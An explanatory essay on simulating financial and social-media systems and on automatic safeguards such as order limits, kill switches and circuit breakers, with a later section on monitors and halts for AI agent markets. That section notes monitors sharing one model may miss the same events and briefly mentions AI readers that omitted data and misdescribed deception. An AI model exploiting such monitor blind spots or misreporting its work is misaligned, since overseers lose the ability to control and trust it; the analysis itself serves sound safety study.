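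Sarah Breeden has suggested that central banks could use a digital twin of the financial system to simulate how its participants interact and generate scenarios of what might go wrong. A digital twin is a simulation of one particular system, such as a jet engine, that its users keep up to date with data from the real one. Breeden did not describe a working digital twin of the financial system.

A digital twin of the financial system would be much harder to build than one of an engine. An engine's parts obey known physical laws, while a financial twin would have to predict how thousands of firms will respond to conditions they have never met. Data alone may not show this, since a stop-loss order produces no trade until a price triggers it. Publishing the twin's forecasts could also change the market. If the Bank of England announced that the twin had forecast a sell-off, traders might sell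 at once.

One way to learn the rules is to ask the firms. The Bank's system-wide exploratory scenario, which finished in 2024, asked about 50 financial firms how they would respond to an imaginary market shock. In a second round, the firms could respond to each other's answers. Some funds were counting on borrowing more from banks than the banks were prepared to lend, which no single firm could have discovered from its own plans. But firms may act differently when real money is at stake, and a two-round exercise cannot reproduce trading programs that respond to each other thousands of times a minute.

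### Simulated social media

In *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg used a simulation to test social media reforms. They gave 500 language-model agents the profiles of respondents to an American election survey and let them post, repost and follow one another on a very simple platform.

Three familiar problems appeared even though the platform had no elaborate ranking algorithm. Agents mostly followed others with similar politics, a few accounts received most of the attention, and more partisan accounts gained more influence. Reposting helps explain this. A repost brings the author new followers, who then see and repost more of the author's posts, so small early leads grow.

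Larooij and Törnberg then tried six reforms, none of which solved all three problems. A newest-first feed spread attention most evenly but increased the advantage of extreme accounts. Promoting posts likely to build understanding between political opponents weakened the link between partisanship and influence but concentrated attention on fewer accounts. Showing users more posts from the other political side had no significant effect.

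Unlike the Facebook and X experiments, the simulation changes the feed for every user at once. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's engagement-ranked feed showed angrier posts than a newest-first feed. The simulation's finding about newest-first feeds need not conflict with this, because Larooij and Törnberg compared them with a much simpler feed than Twitter's and measured the influence of partisan accounts rather than the anger in posts.

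The result mainly shows that a complicated ranking algorithm isn't necessary to produce these problems. It is weaker evidence about how well a reform would work on a real platform, because real people have friends, get bored and leave, and a language model asked to play a Republican or a Democrat may produce a caricature. A caricature could quite easily seem believable, and in a separate 2025 review of simulations with language-model agents, Larooij and Törnberg found that believability was the main test of the agents' behaviour in many studies.

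### Testing a simulation's forecasts

A simulation has predictive value if it correctly forecasts the effect of a change that its builders did not use to tune it. To test this, the builders would have to freeze the model and publish a forecast, with a range, before anyone knows the result. The forecast should also beat a simple guess, such as no change, and the forecasts of rival models that fit the past equally well.

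Researchers could start by simulating experiments that can also be run in real life. For example, they might simulate a platform where a small group of users switches to a newest-first feed, as in the Facebook study, and forecast how much uncivil content and how many untrustworthy sources the group will see. If the model's forecasts are accurate for several such experiments, researchers will have more reason to trust its simulation of a switch for everyone. Language-model agents would need to be tested on new experiments, because the Facebook study's results may be in their training data.

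Rule changes in stock markets also offer chances to test simulations. From 2016 to 2018, a US pilot raised the minimum price step from one cent to five for 1,200 smaller-company stocks, while similar stocks kept the old rule. A modeller could have forecast the effect on spreads and order book depth, then compared the forecast with what happened in both groups.

The consultant Eric Bonabeau described a late-1990s simulation of the Nasdaq exchange in which smaller price steps could widen bid-ask spreads. This was surprising, because the price step sets a lower limit on the spread. The economist Hendrik Bessembinder found that spreads narrowed when Nasdaq moved to one-cent steps in 2001. This doesn't refute the simulation, which had only shown that wider spreads were possible, but a regulator who had relied on it to predict spreads would have been wrong.

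Forecasts of crashes are harder to test because crashes are rare. Suppose one model puts the chance of a severe crash at 5 per cent a year and another puts it at 10 per cent. The chance of ten years without a crash is about 60 per cent under the first model and 35 per cent under the second, so a decade without one would only slightly favour the first. Modellers can learn more quickly by testing the assumptions that matter in a crash, such as how fast market makers cancel their bids when a price drops. They can check this assumption against ultrafast events, which happen many times a day, though market makers may behave differently when every stock is falling.

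## Can halts, delays and automatic limits replace understanding?

Some regulators and firms hope to make interacting algorithms safe with limits that work even if nobody can predict or explain what the algorithms do. An electrical fuse works this way, melting when the current gets too high, whatever the cause. The usual reply is that somebody has to understand the system well enough to choose the limit, because a limit set too high gives no protection.

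### Why a person watching is not enough

One alternative to an automatic limit is a person who watches the system and steps in when something goes wrong. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why this often fails in industrial plants. Because designers automate what they can, the operator rarely runs the process by hand and gradually loses the skill, but taking over in a crisis demands more skill than usual. Watching is also hard, because even a motivated person can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens.

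Bainbridge thought automatic shutdown was the straightforward answer when stopping is simple and cheap. Shutdown doesn't work for an aircraft in flight, which somebody has to keep stable. A single trading program is usually easy to stop, but a whole market is more like an aircraft in flight.

Knight Capital shows what can happen when a firm relies on people to notice a fault. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied, describes how a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. Old code on that server was supposed to send small orders until it had filled a customer's order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted the filled shares, so on 1 August 2012 the old code kept sending orders after customers' orders had been filled, and turned 212 of them into 4 million trades.

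Before the market opened that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that identified the error. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the open, senior staff saw a large position building up but couldn't quickly tell where it came from. In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code there too.

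Knight could have limited the loss by disconnecting the whole system without first diagnosing the fault. Instead, its staff looked for the fault while the system kept trading, and they made the problem worse by acting on a mistaken explanation. They had no written procedure for when to disconnect the system.

### Order limits and kill switches

An order limit is a check that a program makes before an order leaves the firm. If the order is too large, or would take the firm's total position over a set amount, the program blocks it. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires US brokers to have such controls.

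Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. In 45 minutes, the firm built up about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, an average of roughly $2.5 million a second. At that rate, a working limit would have stopped the orders in under a second. A program that compared the orders entering the router with those leaving it would also have detected the problem. Neither check would have required anyone to know that the old code existed.

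Citigroup's London trading desk had more working limits, which prevented a much larger disaster. On 2 May 2022, a trader there meant to sell a $58 million basket of shares but entered 58 million in the field for index units. Each unit was worth roughly $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion. The figures in the table come from the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024).

| Stage | What happened | Value of the sale |
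|---|---|---|
| Order screen | The trader overrides the warnings that allow it | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks | Two limits that traders can't override stop $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Final confirmation | The screen shows the total, and the trader clicks "OK" | $196 billion |
| Trading system | Controls block seven more orders | $189 billion |
| Execution | Controls suspend 242 orders worth $163 billion, and the trader cancels what is left after 14 minutes | $1.4 billion sold |

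The order screen produced 711 warning messages in one pop-up, with only the first 18 lines visible, and the trader could dismiss many of them without scrolling down. The people who were supposed to monitor the desk's trades also failed to respond in time. One team was covering for absent staff on a public holiday and didn't pass on the alerts it received. Another team's software filtered out all but eight of the information alerts, and the team sent its first email about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

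The automatic limits stopped about 94 per cent of the mistaken sale without relying on any theory of how European markets would react, and the trader cancelled most of the rest by hand. Even so, the $1.4 billion of completed sales coincided with a fall of about 4 per cent in an index of European shares, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined the bank £27.8 million, and the PRA, the Bank of England's arm for supervising banks, fined it a further £33.9 million in its *Final Notice* (2024).

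The case also supports the view that somebody has to understand enough to set the limits. One hard block applied to any single order above $2 billion. The basket contained 349 stocks, so the average order was worth about $1.3 billion, too small to be blocked. A limit on the whole basket would have stopped the sale, and Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013. Citigroup had also raised another limit when markets became volatile at the start of the COVID pandemic, and never checked whether the higher level was still suitable. Setting these limits well required knowing how large a normal trade on that desk was, which is much easier than predicting the market.

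A kill switch is a blunter control that cancels a firm's waiting orders and blocks new ones. It worked well for Tyler Capital when its cables failed, but it doesn't remove the shares a firm already holds. If Knight had used one after ten minutes, it would still have had to sell the positions it had built up by then, which would have been worth more than a billion dollars at its average rate of trading.

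Limits on individual firms also do little about interactions. Each of the ten news-driven sellers described earlier would pass a limit of 1,000 shares.

### Halting a market

Exchanges deal with interactions between algorithms by limiting a share's price instead of one firm's orders. In the United States, a program calculates a band around each share's average price over the past five minutes. For a large company the band is usually 5 per cent, so a share that has averaged $100 can't trade below $95 or above $105. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes and restarts with an auction.

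The band acts immediately, so human reaction times don't matter. Super Micro's 26 per cent jump in 25 milliseconds happened before these bands existed. The 10 per cent band that normally applies to smaller companies would have stopped the jump less than halfway. But most ultrafast events are far too small to reach a band.

A separate rule stops trading across the whole stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent. These two halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of the trading day. A 20 per cent fall ends trading for the day.

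On 24 August 2015, share prices fell sharply at the opening, though not by enough to stop the whole market. SEC staff later counted 1,278 pauses in 471 individual shares and exchange-traded funds. These funds hold baskets of shares, and arbitrageurs normally keep each fund's price close to its basket's value. With many of the shares paused, arbitrageurs couldn't tell what the baskets were worth or safely hedge their trades. Some funds fell much further than the shares they held. Each pause followed its rule, but together they interfered with the trading that would have corrected prices. Exchanges later changed how paused shares reopen.

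The 7 per cent rule stopped the whole market on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the pandemic spread. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and calmed the market. Its members had helped to design or run the system, so they were not neutral. On three of the four days the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt, but it never fell by as much as 13 per cent. Nobody can rerun those days without the halts, so it is unclear whether they helped or made little difference.

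A halt can also cause the selling it is meant to stop. If the market is down 6 per cent and a halt is close, a fund that must raise cash by this evening has a reason to sell at once, because it may not be able to sell later. Its sale brings the halt closer, which gives other funds the same reason to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect. In the model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Hui Chen and colleagues, a halt makes prices more volatile as they approach the threshold and more likely to reach it.

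China may have experienced a magnet effect, in which traders hurry to sell before a halt, in January 2016. A new system paused trading after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market after 7 per cent. On 7 January, the fall reached 7 per cent within about two minutes of the market reopening from the first pause. Regulators suspended the system that day, its fourth in use. Chinese shares were already falling for other reasons, so the episode doesn't show how much of the selling came from fear of the halt. The US working group found no significant magnet effect in March 2020. The American thresholds are further apart, and the first two only pause trading, so sellers have less reason to hurry.

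Someone who sets a market-wide threshold therefore has to predict how traders across the whole system will respond to it, whereas Citigroup's managers needed to know only what was normal on one desk.

### Speed bumps and batch auctions

Speed bumps and batch auctions are mainly meant to stop fast firms from profiting from other firms' out-of-date prices. The US exchange IEX delays orders by 350 microseconds by sending them through a long coil of optical fibre. Delaying everyone equally doesn't change whose order arrives first, but IEX uses undelayed data to update certain orders, whose prices automatically follow the best prices elsewhere. This lets it update those prices before a fast trader's order arrives.

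Other exchanges delay only the traders who want to accept an offer, which gives market makers time to cancel. The Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced such a delay in 2015, lasting a random 1 to 3 milliseconds. Haoming Chen and colleagues found in *The Value of a Millisecond* that the delay protected market makers on Alpha but raised costs for traders in the wider market. A market maker who sees a large buyer arrive on another exchange can cancel its offer on Alpha before the buyer can accept it. In 2020 the SEC rejected a similar one-sided delay proposed by the US exchange Cboe EDGA.

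Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim made a more radical proposal in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as 100 milliseconds, and then hold an auction, instead of matching orders one at a time. Everyone who trades in the auction would get the same price. If buyers want 500 shares at up to $100.03 and 500 at up to $100.01, and sellers offer 500 at $99.98 or more and 500 at $100.00 or more, the exchange can match all 1,000 shares at $100.00.

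Periodic auctions make a tiny speed advantage nearly worthless. A firm that is 50 microseconds faster than its rival benefits only if news arrives so close to an auction that it can respond in time and its rival can't. With an auction every 100 milliseconds, this would happen about one time in 2,000. If several firms notice the same stale offer in time, they have to outbid each other for it.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that trading would cost 17 per cent less without latency arbitrage, which suggests that replacing continuous trading with frequent auctions could be worthwhile. But there is little direct evidence from large modern markets. Taiwan's stock exchange held an auction every few seconds until it switched to continuous trading in March 2020, and the short auctions on some European venues run alongside continuous trading. Exchanges earn money from fast connections and data, so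 they have a reason to resist the change.

Neither device would necessarily prevent a crash. With an auction every 100 milliseconds, the four-minute plunge of 2010 would have taken 2,400 auctions, and a large seller could have lowered the price in each one. Auctions at that rate are also still too fast for a person to follow. But they would make the records easier to understand, because an investigator would no longer need to know which of two orders in the same interval arrived first.

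### Limits on forwarding and staged updates

WhatsApp can't read its users' messages, so it can't judge whether a forwarded message is true. In January 2019 it reduced the number of chats a user could forward a message to at once from 20 to five. In April 2020 it lowered the limit to one for messages that had already been forwarded many times, and later reported that forwarding of these messages had fallen by 70 per cent.

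Such a limit may work for some rumours and not others. If a tenth of readers forward a rumour to 20 new people each, the number of new readers doubles every round. With a limit of five, it halves, and the rumour dies out. But if half of all readers forward the rumour, the number of new readers still grows 2.5-fold every round under the lower limit. Philipe Melo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from simulations in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019), where limits considerably delayed the spread of messages but couldn't stop highly viral ones. Forwarding limits also slow accurate warnings as much as false ones.

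In computer security, the nearest equivalent is to release an update in stages. A supplier first sends it to 1 per cent of machines and continues only if those machines keep working. CrowdStrike's faulty update might then have crashed about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million, and the company could have stopped the release without knowing why they crashed.

However, the other 99 per cent of machines may be open to attack while they wait. Breeden points out that attackers can work backwards from a released patch to find the flaw it fixes. A longer wait therefore reduces the damage from a bad update but increases the damage from an attack. A supplier has to estimate both risks to decide how long to wait.

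### Automatic limits for AI agents

In her speech of 30 June 2026, Breeden said that relying on a person to approve every action by an AI agent was "unlikely to be realistic". If a firm's agents take 50,000 actions a day and a person spends ten seconds on each, the firm needs about 17 people working eight-hour shifts just to click "approve". The case of Citigroup's trader suggests that they would not read each request carefully.

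She raised the possibility of market-wide controls, such as circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Some press coverage made this sound closer to a policy. In *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, Seers listed the switches among measures "under consideration", and Computer Weekly put them in its headline, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. In the speech itself, she presented the need for such controls as a question for simulations to explore, along with whether firms could build public policy goals into their agents' objectives.

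The speech did not say whom the switch would stop or what would trigger it, and a working switch would need both to be settled. If it stopped only AI agents, exchanges would have to know which orders came from them, and the market could lose many of its buyers just when they were needed. If it stopped everyone, it would be much like existing circuit breakers, which halt trading whether people or programs cause the fall. A special switch would add most if it acted before prices moved far, but regulators would then need a reliable sign that agents were about to cause trouble.

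*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a more detailed design for markets in which AI agents trade services with one another. Monitors would watch for warning signs such as a sudden rise in transactions or one group of agents taking most of the computing power. Depending on how serious the problem looked, the response might range from higher fees or a cap on how often particular agents could act to a pause of all non-essential activity. Some automated overseers would have the power to stop agents faster than any person could.

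Stopping an agent is difficult because it may have passed parts of its task to others. The system would have to track and stop all of that work too. It would also need a safe way to restart after a false alarm.

The design still requires understanding. After a halt, someone would have to analyse the problem, classify it and, if necessary, contain it before the market could fully reopen. The pause gives them time to find an explanation, which is useful if that takes an hour but much less so if it takes five months, as the official report on the 2010 crash did.

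Tomašev and colleagues rely on several layers of defence that should mostly fail for different reasons. If four monitors each miss a tenth of dangerous events and their misses are independent, only one event in 10,000 gets past all four. But if they all run on the same AI model, they may tend to miss the same events, and as many as one in ten may get past them all. METR's experience with AI readers that left out data and misdescribed deception is a reason to take this risk seriously. Nobody has tested the full design in a working market.

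### Who is responsible when nobody foresaw the harm?

A limit can reduce harm without telling anyone whom to blame for the harm that remains. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that in some groups of people and AI agents nobody can assign responsibility properly. They require four things of any fair assignment:

- Only someone whose action affected the outcome can bear responsibility.
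- Nobody's share can exceed the probability with which they could have predicted the outcome.
- At least one participant must bear a meaningful share.
- The shares must add up to 100 per cent.

They then consider a loop in which people and AI agents respond to one another. Each agent gets a score from 0 to 1 for how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and another for how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Multiplying the two gives its autonomy. If the least autonomous agent in the loop scores Λ, the theorem holds that no participant can predict certain joint outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ. With n participants, the shares can therefore add up to at most n(1 − Λ), which is less than 1 whenever

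Λ > 1 − 1/n.

For a loop of three participants, the threshold is about 0.67. At 0.7, each participant can bear at most 30 per cent of the responsibility, so at least 10 per cent belongs to nobody. The paper's invented trading system scores 0.621, just below the threshold.

The conclusion depends mostly on the rule that ties responsibility to prediction. If two drivers each run a red light, with a 1 per cent chance of a crash, and they collide, the rule allows each to bear at most 1 per cent of the responsibility. The other 98 per cent is unassigned, even though no AI was involved. Courts, by contrast, can hold a driver fully liable for taking a risk that was unlikely to end badly. The example also casts doubt on the claim that a fair assignment always exists below the threshold, because the proof assumes that the participants' predicted probabilities add up to at least 1, and the drivers'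 add up to only 0.02.

The theorem also leaves out loops that amplify changes without settling, such as the one that drove up the price of the book about flies. The threshold rises with the number of participants, so a loop of ten can have more autonomous agents than a loop of three and still pass, although most people would find it harder to decide who was to blame for the larger loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga checked their formulas on 3,000 randomly generated groups, but they acknowledge that this tests only whether the model is consistent, not whether it describes real systems.

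The paper is still right that blame is hard to divide when everyone's action depended on everyone else's. Regulators deal with this in practice by assigning duties in advance. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls without having to show that anyone had foreseen the 45 minutes of mistaken trading. The market access rule also requires a broker's chief executive to certify the firm's controls every year. Assigning duties works well when one firm breaks a clear duty, but it doesn't help much when several firms each obey the rules and cause a crash together.

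### Who pays for a halt

The four market-wide halts of March 2020 lasted an hour in total, or about 0.7 per cent of that month's trading time. Averaged over all investors, this is a small burden for the protection it provides, but it falls on those who needed to trade during that hour. A fund may have to pay investors who are withdrawing money, and a bank may be unable to hedge an option whose value is still changing. The fastest programs are the most likely to avoid these problems by selling just before a halt.

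On 24 August 2015, some small investors lost money because their stop-loss orders sold their funds at extremely low prices. They had set these automatic limits to protect themselves, and the limits worked as instructed, but the investors no longer owned the funds when prices recovered soon afterwards.

Not halting also does harm, including to outsiders. In 37 stocks, Knight's mistaken trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by over 10 per cent. Some other traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

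A halt does much more harm when people depend on the system from minute to minute. If AI agents come to pay bills and order goods for millions of people, switching them all off could leave customers unable to buy food. Breeden asks whether banks need arrangements that let one institution take over another's basic functions during a disruption, as a Ukrainian programme launched in 2022 does. With such a backup, switching off a faulty system before anyone has explained the fault would do less harm.
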